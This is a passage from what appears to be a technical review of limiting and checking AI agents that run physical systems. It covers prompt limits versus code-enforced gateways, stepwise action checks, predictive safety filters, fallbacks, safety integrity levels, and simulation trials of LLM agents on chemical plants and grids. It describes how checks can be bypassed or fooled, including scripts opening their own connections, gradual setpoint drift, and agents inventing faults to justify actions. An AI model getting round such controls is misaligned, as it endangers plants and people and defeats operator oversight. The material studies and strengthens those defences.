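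Three cars also made the same mistake at the same closure. Cars with the same software tend to act alike, as batteries do when they respond to the same price, so a single fault can recur across the fleet until the company corrects it. The weak point here is perception, which a car needs to recognise a construction zone. The DMV's remedy avoids relying on it, because a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway.

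| Case | Decision and pace | AI's authority | Override or fallback | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | Robot traffic; pace not stated | Closed loop | Not stated | 10% less travel time | Amazon, in Infobae |
| Komatsu mine trucks | Driving, continuous | Closed loop | Not stated | 11.5 billion tonnes moved | Komatsu, in Canadian Mining Journal |
| EACON gold mine | Driving six trucks, continuous | Closed loop, day shift | Not stated | None yet | EACON, the supplier |
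| Felixstowe | Driving, continuous; routes sent by network | Closed loop | Not stated | Fleet of 100, including new order | The port and Westwell, in Fleetpoint |
| Hong Kong | Driving six trucks, continuous | Closed loop | Automatic stop, emergency stop rods | Speed and load match other trucks | The operator, in The Standard |
| Aurora | Highway driving, continuous | Closed loop | Observers on many trucks | Over 250,000 driverless miles | Aurora, in Jacobs |
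| Waymo | City driving, continuous | Closed loop | Remote staff give information | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo; IIHS found 81% over fewer miles |

### From city cars to heavy trucks

Waymo's result is good evidence that software can drive a car well in a city, but several conditions are different for a freight truck. A loaded US truck can weigh 36 tonnes, about 16 times as much as an electric car. At 65 miles per hour, it has roughly 100 times the kinetic energy of that car at 25 miles per hour. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 105 metres to stop once the brakes engage, so its sensors must detect hazards much further away than a city car's.

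The roads also differ. Aurora's trucks drive mostly on highways, which Waymo's comparison excludes and where Waymo's cars have had their most publicised failures. Waymo's smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48 per cent. These collisions matter particularly for heavy trucks, which may have to stop beside fast traffic.

Truck drivers are also harder to outperform than the average motorist, because they are professionals with legal limits on their hours. Part of Waymo's advantage comes from the drunk and exhausted people in its comparison group. A fair test would compare driverless trucks with professional drivers on the same highways.

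Aurora's record is still far too short for that. If its "perfect" record means no injury crashes in 250,000 miles, the true rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 12 per million miles, more than three times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in cities. A fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 1,000 miles a day, would need nearly four years to match the distance Waymo has already driven. Waymo considers even that distance too short to report fatal crashes separately.

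## How limits on an agent's actions work and what they can guarantee

Operating experience builds up too slowly to show that an AI agent is safe, so an operator has to limit its actions beforehand. A program can enforce limits on settings exactly, but limits on measured results are only as reliable as the predictions behind them, as was the case in the cooling trials by Google DeepMind and Trane.

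### Why a prompt does not enforce a limit

The easiest way to limit an LLM agent is to put the limit in its prompt, for example by telling it never to set the supply air temperature above 21 °C. The model will usually comply, but the instruction is only part of the text from which it generates its next command, and nothing in the prompt can block a command that breaks the limit.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The paper treats such an agent as "a fallible operator", not as a safety controller. It recommends enforcing limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary program code between the agent and the equipment. A request outside the limits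 should fail closed, meaning that the code blocks it before it reaches the hardware.

The prompt still affects how often an agent makes bad requests. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports simulations of a distillation column in which an agent abandoned the product specification in six of ten runs at one operating point. After a one-line change to the prompt, it did so in none of ten. This is an improvement, but ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in four.

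A penalty in a reinforcement-learning controller's reward has the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and for reinforcement learning without a model of the system being controlled, it lists "none intrinsic".

Code can only check the commands that pass through it, so a script that opens its own connection to the control system bypasses every limit in the agent's software. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read data but write only to the few channels that its task requires, and no change to the agent's code can remove that restriction. They also recommend a shared lock on each instrument, so that two programs cannot command it at the same time.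 The lock should expire if the program holding it fails, and an operator should be able to revoke it at any point.

### One setpoint change, check by check

The Korean air-handling plant sends all of its agent's commands through a single path. Suppose the agent asks to raise the supply-air setpoint from 18 to 19 °C. According to Joo and Kim, the action check then works through these steps:

1. It looks for the setpoint on the list that the agent may change in this run. During the trials the list had only one entry.
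2. It compares the new value with the permitted range, which for supply air was 15 to 21 °C.
3. It checks whether a person has written to the plant recently. This keeps the agent from overriding an operator who has just stepped in.
4. It compares the size of the step with the largest step allowed.
5. It adds up the automated changes over the past hour and in total. The total could not exceed 3 °C.
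6. It checks that enough time has passed since the previous change.
7. It writes the new value, reads it back from the plant and logs the command. Refused commands go into the log as well.

A permission list can also depend on the plant's condition. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant and several kinds of action check. One kind of check distinguishes normal operation, upsets and emergencies, and bars setpoint changes in an emergency. It also requires the agent to support each action with measurements. The language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence, because the model could otherwise justify an action by inventing a fault.

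All of these checks rely on recent data. *Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (Sathyavageeswaran, Nath and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edge computer running several AI services may not crash when its network is congested. The services keep producing outputs from old readings, and each looks healthy on its own. A check should therefore reject readings older than a set age. The paper proposes ranking the services by how urgently they need protection, but this design has not yet been tested on hardware.

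The read-back in step 7 catches failed writes, including those where the commands were logged as successful. In an engineering design example from *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program saves a drawing successfully, but the dimension that the agent meant to change is still 1.5 mm.

Even a correct read-back only confirms that the controller received the number. In the OperAItor simulation, a fault can keep a hydrogen vent from opening beyond 20 per cent while the controller and the safety system both command it to open fully. To detect this fault, the check has to compare the pressure afterwards with the pressure the change should have produced.

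### Small steps that add up

New Belgium's rule allows setpoint increases of up to 10 per cent without approval. Ten successive 10 per cent increases would raise a setpoint from 100 to about 259, even though each one would comply with the rule.

An hourly limit slows this drift but does not stop it. At 3 per cent an hour, a setpoint still doubles in a day. The plant also needs a cumulative limit, measured from a fixed reference:

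|new setpoint − reference| ≤ largest total change

A person has to choose the reference point for the cumulative limit and decide when to move it. If the software updates the reference point after every accepted change, the limit restricts only the size of each change and no longer the total.

Cumulative limits on individual setpoints do not prevent dangerous combinations of changes. An agent could overheat a reactor by raising its feed and reducing its cooling, even if each change stayed well within its own limits. Detecting such combinations requires some model of how the plant responds.

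### Testing an action in simulation

A setpoint can be within its range and still be wrong for the plant at that moment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* gives the example of a temperature target that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full capacity. A forward simulation can reveal this by copying the plant's current state into a model, applying the proposed action and calculating what happens next.

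Let x̂₀ be the estimated state now, u the proposed action, ŵ the assumed disturbances and f the model:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = f(x̂ₖ, u, ŵₖ)

Each safety limit j is written as gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, and the states that satisfy all of them form the safe set. The check accepts u only if

gⱼ(x̂ₖ) + mⱼ ≤ 0 for every limit j and every step k from 1 to H

H is the horizon, the number of steps the simulation covers, and mⱼ is a safety margin. For a pressure limit of 3,000 kPa and a margin of 50 kPa, the predicted pressure may not exceed 2,950 kPa at any step. Rosenthal's check uses a horizon of 30 minutes and nine limits, including limits on product purity and liquid levels.

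This rule can be too strict during a fault. If the pressure is going to reach its limit anyway, the check blocks an action that would delay the trip but not prevent it, along with the harmful ones. Alhazmi therefore simulates both the proposed action and doing nothing. His check rejects an action that would cause a trip that would not otherwise happen, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or reduce certain safety margins more than doing nothing would.

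Vyas and Mercangöz compare both approaches. One of their checks rejects any action predicted to violate a limit. It also rejects an action if the smallest margin would fall more than 0.2 below its value with no action, on a scale where 1 is the normal operating point and 0 is the limit. Another check searches for an action that restores normal operation. If it finds none, it can choose the action that most improves on doing nothing. This version is better suited to an emergency, but it can approve an action that still ends in a trip.

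### Safety beyond the horizon

A 30-minute simulation checks only the first 30 minutes after an action, so an action that starts slowly filling a tank passes the test even if the tank would overflow after 40 minutes.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) closes this gap by requiring the last predicted state to lie in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The paper's program, a predictive safety filter, accepts an action only if it can find a plan that starts with that action and ends in the terminal set.

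If the model is perfect and the filter starts with a safe plan, a safe next move always exists, no matter what the agent proposes. Suppose the plan has N steps. The filter carries out the first step, then looks for a new safe plan from the resulting state. If it finds one, the same reasoning applies to that plan. If not, the remaining N − 1 steps of the old plan are still safe and lead into the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

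Real models have errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for them by tightening the limits for later steps, because errors grow with time, and their guarantee becomes a probability:

Pr(all states and inputs stay within their limits at all times) ≥ p

Other filters give a stronger guarantee but rely on a stronger assumption. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) proves that the limits hold at all times, provided every disturbance falls within an assumed set. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a way to bring the system back within its limits after an unexpected disturbance has pushed it past them.

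A terminal set, from which the system can be kept safe indefinitely, is easier to find for the pendulum that Wabersich and Zeilinger tested than for a refinery with hundreds of interacting variables. The checks that Alhazmi, Rosenthal, and Vyas and Mercangöz built for chemical plants simulate only a fixed period, so they don't guarantee safety after it ends.

### Where predictions fail

If deposits have built up in a heat exchanger that is modelled as clean, the simulation will overestimate the cooling, and the margin has to cover the difference. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, an action predicted to stop exactly one margin short of the real limit will break that limit 16 per cent of the time when the margin is one standard deviation, 2.3 per cent when it is two, and 0.1 per cent when it is three. The cooling controller that Google DeepMind and Trane tested used a margin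 of one standard deviation, calculated from the disagreement among its neural networks instead of the true error. That margin may be acceptable for chilled water in an office building, but not for a reactor.

Vyas and Mercangöz used the same model for the simulated plant and for each check, so the checks had no model error. They did this to compare the checks on equal terms. A check on a real plant would have a less accurate model and make more mistakes.

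Unmeasured disturbances cause a similar problem. Alhazmi's check has no measurement of the true disturbance, so it can approve an action that later contributes to a trip. Rosenthal's simulation assumes a constant feed for the next 30 minutes, so a change after ten minutes would invalidate its prediction.

These checks can also miss gradual drift, even with a perfect model, because they evaluate each action as though the agent would do nothing afterwards. In Rosenthal's column, the agent sometimes adopted the plant's drifting state as its new target. The check accepted the early proposals because each led to a stable prediction with all nine margins positive. By the time it blocked one, the product was well off specification. A cumulative limit measured from the original target should stop this kind of drift earlier, and it needs no prediction.

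### Refusing an action or replacing it

A check that finds an unsafe action can refuse it or replace it. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter replaces it with the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖, over all actions u that begin a safe plan

If the agent's proposed action is safe, the distance is zero and the action goes through unchanged. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) applies a similar rule to simulated power grids. The program simulates one step ahead and, if a line would overload, searches a small prepared set of alternatives for the safe action that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls. The choice of distance matters because, by this measure, disconnecting a line can be as near to the proposal as slightly reducing one generator's output.

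Suppose an agent wants to raise a furnace from 800 to 850 °C and the simulation shows that anything up to 830 °C is safe. Refusal leaves the furnace at 800 °C. Replacement sets it to 830 °C, which keeps more of the benefit but puts the furnace at the edge of the simulated safe range, where a model error does the most harm. Replacement can also break up a combined action. If the agent wanted more feed and more cooling, and the program reduces only the cooling, the result may be worse than either the original action or no action.

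For a robot or a vehicle, a command that breaks a limit usually has to be replaced, because the motors need some command at every moment. An LLM agent that changes a setpoint every few minutes can wait, so it is usually better to refuse the proposal, which leaves a clear record and lets the agent revise. The tutorial on fault-tolerant control recommends stating which limit the proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator. Alhazmi allows one revision, and Vyas and Mercangöz allow up to three. Without a cap, retries can take more time than the plant's operation allows, and the agent may eventually submit a bad proposal that the check misses.

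### Designing the fallback

Refusing an action is safe only if the plant can safely remain in its current state. When it cannot, or when the agent has run out of attempts, something else has to take over. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* requires software that enforces the limits, a hard-coded fallback controller and an independent monitor for the sensors before a language model is given more than an advisory role. The review found none of these in current prototypes for building control.

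The simplest fallback is to keep the last accepted setpoint. In Rosenthal's simulations, however, the check had accepted several steps of the agent's drift, so the last accepted target was itself off specification. The check limited the damage, but it also blocked recovery when the agent proposed returning to the original target, because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. A safer fallback is a setpoint that engineers have chosen and tested in advance, with a gradual route back to it. Joo and Kim's software restored the original setpoint after every run and read it back.

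A complete shutdown is a good fallback for a sorting line or a warehouse robot. In a chemical plant, however, stopping is itself risky because incidents are concentrated in startups and shutdowns, as Alhazmi notes. Stopping also means lost production.

The handover can disturb the plant as well. If a conventional controller's accumulated-error term, I, restarts at zero, the valve may jump. Vyas and Mercangöz's controllers use a standard remedy when they switch from manual to automatic control:

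I = current valve position − b − Kp · e

Here b is the controller's normal output, Kp is its gain and e is the current error. The new output, b + Kp · e + I, then equals the current valve position, so the valve moves only as the error changes. A handover from an AI that sets valves directly needs the same precaution.

### How long a person has to approve

Human approval is a useful limit only if the person has enough time. Both Alhazmi and Vyas and Mercangöz estimate the time left by dividing the distance to the limit by the rate of change:

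time to limit = (limit − current value) / rate of change

An operator has to approve an action in whatever time the other delays leave before the trip. For example, a pressure that is 50 kPa below its trip point when the alarm sounds, and rising by 10 kPa a minute, will reach that point in five minutes. If the language model's proposal arrives three minutes after the alarm, the delay Alhazmi assumes, and the pressure takes another minute to respond to the action, the operator has one minute to read the proposal, understand it and decide.

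The estimate also assumes that the pressure rises at a constant rate. If the rate increases by 2 kPa a minute every minute, the pressure reaches the trip after 3.7 minutes, leaving no time for approval. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the estimate as a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction of the trip. Their results don't show the effect of such delays, because they stopped the simulated clock while the agent was deciding.

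When there is too little time for a person to approve an action, requiring approval in effect leaves the decision to the safety system. A plant could instead approve certain protective actions in advance, such as a small cut in production, and still require individual approval for actions that push the plant harder. Engineers have to identify the protective actions for each plant. In the OperAItor reactor, for example, the reaction absorbs heat and the incoming feed helps keep the temperature down, so the first response to high pressure is to cut the heating and open the vents but leave the feed running.

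### Safety integrity levels and the demand rate

If every other limit fails, the safety instrumented system has to act. In the OperAItor plant, it cuts the reactor's heating at 4.00 bar and stops the whole plant at 4.35 bar. The agent cannot change these thresholds, and the safety system's commands override the agent's. These protections are unrealistically reliable because they respond to the true pressure, whereas a real safety system relies on its own sensors, which can fail.

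In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion when the safety system must act. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a range for the probability that the system fails on a demand. International standards define four levels, with level 4 the strictest. The table shows what levels 1 to 3 imply if every failed demand leads to an accident.

| Level | Fails in | Average time between accidents, one demand per decade | Average time between accidents, one demand per year |
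|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 100 to 1,000 years | 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 10,000 to 100,000 years | 1,000 to 10,000 years |

The times come from a simple product:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a protective system fails once in 100 demands. At one demand per decade, the plant would have 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. If an agent causes a demand every year, the rate rises to about one in 100 years. The protective system is as reliable as before, but accidents are as frequent as if it had dropped a whole integrity level.

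An agent can add demands on the safety system by running a plant close to a limit, where it is often most efficient but where a small disturbance can push it to that limit. The agent may also respond to a fault that does not exist, or make changes so quickly that the process starts to oscillate. But an agent that corrects upsets early prevents demands, and could make a plant with many upsets safer.

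More frequent testing can make up for some extra demands. A shut-off valve may stick and go unnoticed until the next test. For a simple system, the average probability of failure is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. With 0.02 failures a year and annual tests, the probability is 0.01. Testing every six months halves it, which offsets a doubling of the demand rate but not a tenfold increase.

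A plant should therefore count demands from the day the agent starts. If the plant used to have one per decade, two in the first year would be strong evidence of a problem, because the old rate would produce that many in only about 0.5 per cent of years. A first year without any demand is much less informative, because even at an average of one a year, 37 per cent of years have none.

The action check does not replace a safety instrumented system. Alhazmi claims no integrity level for his check, and Vyas and Mercangöz did not derive their simulated protections from a formal study of integrity levels. Unless a plant has formally assessed the integrity level of its own check, it should assume when calculating risk that the check could miss any bad action.

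### Tight limits and lost benefit

Stricter limits on an agent can prevent more harm, but they can also reduce its benefits, and a check that refused every action would eliminate them. At the Korean plant, raising the supply-air temperature by 1 °C warms the test chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The full permitted range of 6 °C would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit of 3 °C reduced that to about 0.5 °C. The agent's task was to raise the chamber by 0.6 °C, and it could succeed only because the target band began at a rise of 0.3 °C.

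Limits can also be so tight that normal operation violates them. Rosenthal set both the target and the upper limit for product purity at 99 per cent. The conventional controller often settled a few hundredths of a percentage point higher, which the check treated as a violation. At one operating point where the plant was otherwise running well, all 50 runs ended at the first step because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The limit needs to be far enough from the target to allow for ordinary variation.

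*Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) describes a filter that does most of its calculation in advance, so it runs faster and needs only a modest computer. This simpler filter may intervene more often and more strongly than one that does the full calculation.

The log of refused commands is the best guide to adjusting the limits. If experienced operators would have approved most of the refused actions, the limits are probably too tight. An empty log is harder to interpret, because the agent may be sending only good commands or the limits may be too loose to stop bad ones. Engineers can test the limits by sending deliberately bad commands to the check that enforces them while it is disconnected from the plant.

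The decision to widen a limit is partly financial. Suppose that wider limits save an extra €50,000 a year but raise the number of demands on the safety system from one to two per decade. If each trip costs €200,000 in lost production, the extra trips cost an average of €20,000 a year. If the safety system fails once in 100 demands and an accident costs €20 million, the added accident risk costs another €20,000 a year on average. The net gain is €10,000 a year, which is less than the uncertainty in any of these figures. If an accident could injure people, the company has to decide how often it may happen before choosing which of the permitted limits saves the most money.

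## Simulation experiments on chemical plants and power grids

Researchers use simulators to test how AI, including language models, handles emergencies, because no plant owner would damage a working reactor for an experiment. Simulators also avoid the main weakness of the before-and-after savings figures from process plants, which is that a change in the weather or the feed could explain the difference. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same fault, with identical sensor noise, under several controllers.

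### A language model in the emergency operator's role

Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, published the most thorough of these experiments in August 2026. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant that control engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, with 41 measurements and 12 controls such as valves. It shuts down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if one of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

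The simulated plant was tested in 13 scenarios. In five, basic control could handle the disturbance, and the right response was not to intervene. In another five, the disturbance drove the reactor pressure to the shutdown limit without intervention. The last three were changes of product grade that basic control could not follow. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, giving 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours each. An episode succeeded if the plant stayed within its hard limits throughout, and a deliberate shutdown counted as a failure.

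Alhazmi weakened the basic control in this test by switching off two parts of a published control strategy for the plant: the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops, which cut production as a limit approaches. The standard for comparison was an expert-built controller with both parts switched on.

At each call, the language model had to choose one action from a menu. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on the trims or the override loops, run one of four prepared procedures (such as cutting production by 25 or 50 per cent), do nothing, or shut the plant down. It had no training on this plant and was given no worked examples, only a description of the instruments, control loops, limits and alarms.

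One decision from a dangerous scenario, in which the mix of reactants has gone wrong, went as follows:

1. After 2.9 hours the reactor-pressure alarm sounds, and the software calls the model for the first time. It may call it up to 12 times in an episode.
2. The software condenses the last four hours of measurements into a summary. This lists the distance to each limit, the estimated time to reach it, the trends, any valves that can open no further, and a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes.
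3. The model tries an action in a simulator of the plant, in this case switching on the composition trims.
4. It returns a diagnosis, chosen from a list of 12, and an action.
5. The action check compares the action with fixed limits. It then simulates the next six hours with and without the action.
6. The accepted action takes effect at 2.95 hours, three minutes after the alarm.

Alhazmi plots an episode of this scenario in which the model first switched on the trims, then cut production, and later adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under basic control it had tripped after about six.

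| Controller | Episodes within limits (of 39) | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – |
| Expert-built controller | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

Basic control failed in all 15 dangerous episodes and in no others. All four model configurations did clearly better, but the differences among them are too small to rank them. The cheapest model did as well as the most expensive, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the summary, the menu and the prepared protections.

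### What the score of 39 is worth

The expert-built controller, which needs no language model, also scored 39, and so did a fixed rule table. The rule table cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protections when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. Alhazmi wrote it from general alarm practice before the main experiment and did not tune it to the scenarios. Operators who only wanted to avoid these trips could therefore install a few lines of ordinary code.

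The language model did better at naming the cause, identifying the fault in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table. The scoring was generous to the model, because a diagnosis counted as correct if any of the model's calls in an episode named an accepted cause. Its final answers were less accurate. The rule table was also not designed for diagnosis. The result still matters in practice because a maintenance crew has to know what to repair.

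Wrong diagnoses also preceded all three trips in the 156 episodes that a model supervised. Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the problem was an imbalance in the reactants, and the stripping column overfilled. Under identical conditions at high effort, it identified the imbalance and kept the plant running. GLM-5.2 caused a trip by treating a disturbance that would have corrected itself as several simultaneous faults. In another episode, it found the right cause but then dropped that diagnosis and responded to a loss of feed that had not happened.

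Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention. Only one of those interventions led to a trip, but a more delicate plant might not tolerate the rest.

The model's caution also costs money. In the dangerous episodes, reactor pressure peaked at an average of 2,774 kPa under Sonnet-5 at high effort and 2,797 kPa under the expert-built controller. For that slightly larger margin, the model ran one of the reactant feeds about 19 per cent lower. The instructions ranked safety above production and did not tell the model to raise output again once the danger had passed.

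One weakness came from the summary, which gave the distance to every safety limit but not the gap between the product's target grade and its measured grade. It listed those only as two separate numbers. When the target dropped from 54 to 40 mol%, the model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the gap to the summary, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 points.

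### How much of the safety came from the check

Alhazmi reran all 39 episodes with Sonnet-5 at high effort after removing the simulation from the check, and again with no check at all. The plant stayed within its limits in every episode both times. In the original run, the simulation had never rejected an action, and the fixed limits had rejected three that were at or just beyond the permitted range. Applying those three unchanged did not affect the outcome.

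The check therefore did not measurably improve safety for this model. But the model still had to choose from the menu, so it could not open a valve or pick a setting that the menu didn't contain, and it could still try out actions in the simulator. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with the configurations that needed the check more. The fixed limits rejected 10 proposals from Sonnet-5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2, and nobody knows what those proposals would have done to the plant.

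The sample is also small for estimating rare failure rates. Even if the 39 episodes were independent, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. The episodes are not independent, because each scenario appears three times.

The check passed every step that led to the three trips, so it could not have prevented them. Each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence caused harm.

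### A distillation column where the agent mostly got in the way

Rosenthal gave an agent a more routine job. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purity targets for the top and bottom products of a simulated 40-stage distillation column. The main rival was a conventional predictive controller, which uses a simplified model of the column and held the purities at fixed targets. The same type of controller carried out the agent's targets. Rosenthal scored each run by how far the products were from specification, added up over time:

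error = ∫ |composition − specification| dt

The agent did better than the predictive controller when the column started far from its specification. Over 16 operating points, the agent's 95th-percentile error was 59, compared with 162 for the controller. The controller's simplified model is least accurate in those conditions, so an agent that revises the targets can help. But about 416 of the agent's 800 runs of this kind collapsed before the end, so an operator could not rely on it for the task.

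The ranking reversed when the column started on specification and only had to absorb a disturbance, which is the usual situation in day-to-day plant operation. The agent's error was 3.9 and the predictive controller's was 0.38. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than the predictive controller, though its error was only about twice as large as the controller's.

Rosenthal also placed the agent above simple PID loops to see whether a plant could run without the predictive controller. All 50 runs finished, but under all four disturbances the column performed worse with the agent than with the same PID loops at fixed targets. After a 20 per cent rise in feed, the median error was 1.02 with the agent and 0.33 without it.

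The action check, with its 30-minute simulated look-ahead and nine constraints, made much more difference here than in Alhazmi's experiment. At the operating point where the agent abandoned the specification in six of ten runs, the check cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77. Even so, none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to within 0.001 of the specification in the simulated hour. The one-line change to the prompt reduced the median error to 0.13 without the check. Correcting the prompt was clearly the better remedy for this fault, but engineers can only do that once someone has found the fault.

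Rosenthal then ran the agent with the check in 200 runs at four operating points. The check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

- 318 blocks replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification.
- 221 blocks replaced the specification with itself, and so changed nothing.
- 51 blocks ended the run at its first decision.

Most of these blocks happened because the purity target was exactly at the safety limit. At the column's normal operating point, the check blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run under three of the five test conditions, so the column effectively ran on fixed targets from the second decision on. Blocking the agent's changes in those runs kept the error equal to or lower than the unchecked agent's. After a 20 per cent drop in feed, the error was 0.06 instead of 0.20.

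### Five ways to check an agent

Vyas and Mercangöz tested different checks on the same plant. Their simulator, OperAItor, models a reactor that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, followed by a distillation column. The simulated plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, 11 protective interlocks, and five pumps that each have a standby. The agent could change setpoints, alter the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling.

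In 18 of the 20 fault scenarios, the plant stops if no agent intervenes. The experiment tested four language models on all 20 scenarios in five set-ups, ranging from no check to rules combined with simulation. The rules check whether the agent has the authority, evidence and procedure to justify its action. The simulation calculates the next 30 minutes. The "judge" is a second call to the same language model.

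| Check | GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20. In the first column, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault persisted. In the others, it decided once per fault, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The two procedures also differ in how they diagnose faults and explain refusals, so the gap between the two GPT-5 nano columns could have more than one cause.

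Using any of these agents gave better results than using none. The checks mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and for the agent that acted repeatedly, but having a language model judge the proposals made results worse in both cases. The checks barely affected the other agents, which fits Alhazmi's finding that a check adds little when the agent seldom proposes anything harmful.

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences mean little. With GPT-5 nano deciding every five minutes, stops fell from nine to five when the simulation check was used. Even if outcomes differed in only four scenarios, all in favour of the check, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The drop from 13 to 7 for Llama with the rules is stronger evidence, because the same favourable assumption gives a probability of one in 32. Part of that gain may have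 come from the form that the rules require the agent to fill in. When a pump failed, Llama did nothing without a check, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes.

An ordinary automatic switch can also start a standby pump. Vyas and Mercangöz did not include a fixed rule table in their comparison, so their study can't show whether these recoveries needed a language model.

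Four of the scenarios involve a loss of condenser cooling. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that could keep the plant within its limits in any of the four. Four plant stops would therefore be a good result for an agent restricted to single actions, and the best results in the table are five stops. A combination of actions might still work. If none does, the right response is an early, orderly shutdown, which is counted as a failure when agents are scored by plant stops.

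Agents also made some faults worse. In one scenario the drum that collects the condensed product was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered its level setpoint, so the control loop drained the drum even faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. A better response, found through the simulation check, was to cut the feed and return less liquid from the drum to the column. In follow-up trials, an operating manual and more information about the process did not reliably improve the agents' choices. Several times they asked for more liquid from a drum that was already running low.

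### Decisions made while the clock is stopped

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision, which matters most in the fastest scenarios. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault, leaving about five minutes for a decision. GPT-5 nano without a check needed 8 seconds per decision on average, but Mistral 7B with the simulation needed 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. On a running plant, that combination would usually have approved the standby pump after the plant had stopped.

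A slow, accurate check can therefore prevent fewer trips than a less accurate one that finishes in time. Most of the delay is computing time, which faster hardware would shorten. With the simulation check, GPT-5 nano's decisions took 147 minutes in total, of which about 117 were spent running the simulation.

An earlier experiment did set a time limit. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested small OpenAI models as agents on simulations of a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. If the agents could not produce an acceptable plan in time, a safety fallback took over. The agents found valid recovery plans within the limit for both processes, which are much simpler than the acetone plant.

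### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

Several programs often share the work of running a power grid, so one can act on another's mistake. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural distribution grid with 97 nodes, many wind and solar generators, and storage in six zones. Every 15 minutes, a forecaster predicted demand and renewable output, an estimator calculated the voltages, and a small language model controlled the storage and decided how much renewable power to curtail, or leave unused. The researchers planted errors in the programs' messages, such as wrong units, swapped values, old data and slow drifts.

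In the worst case without protection, a mistake in scale by the language model pushed the voltage at seven nodes above the limit of 5 per cent over nominal, with a peak of 6.7 per cent. All the sensors were working, and no agent reported an error.

GridAnchor, the researchers' detector, compares the agents' messages with the measurements and a simplified model of the grid. If it finds a mismatch, it replaces the suspect values, queries the dispatching agent again, and adjusts the action only if the new message is still suspect. The researchers compared GridAnchor with simpler detectors that trigger the same repairs, and with a safety filter that adjusts every action to fit the limits without looking for errors. The test covered 16 simulated days, with about 126 planted errors in each run.

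| Set-up | Share of voltages outside limits | Faulty actions carried out per run | Renewable energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
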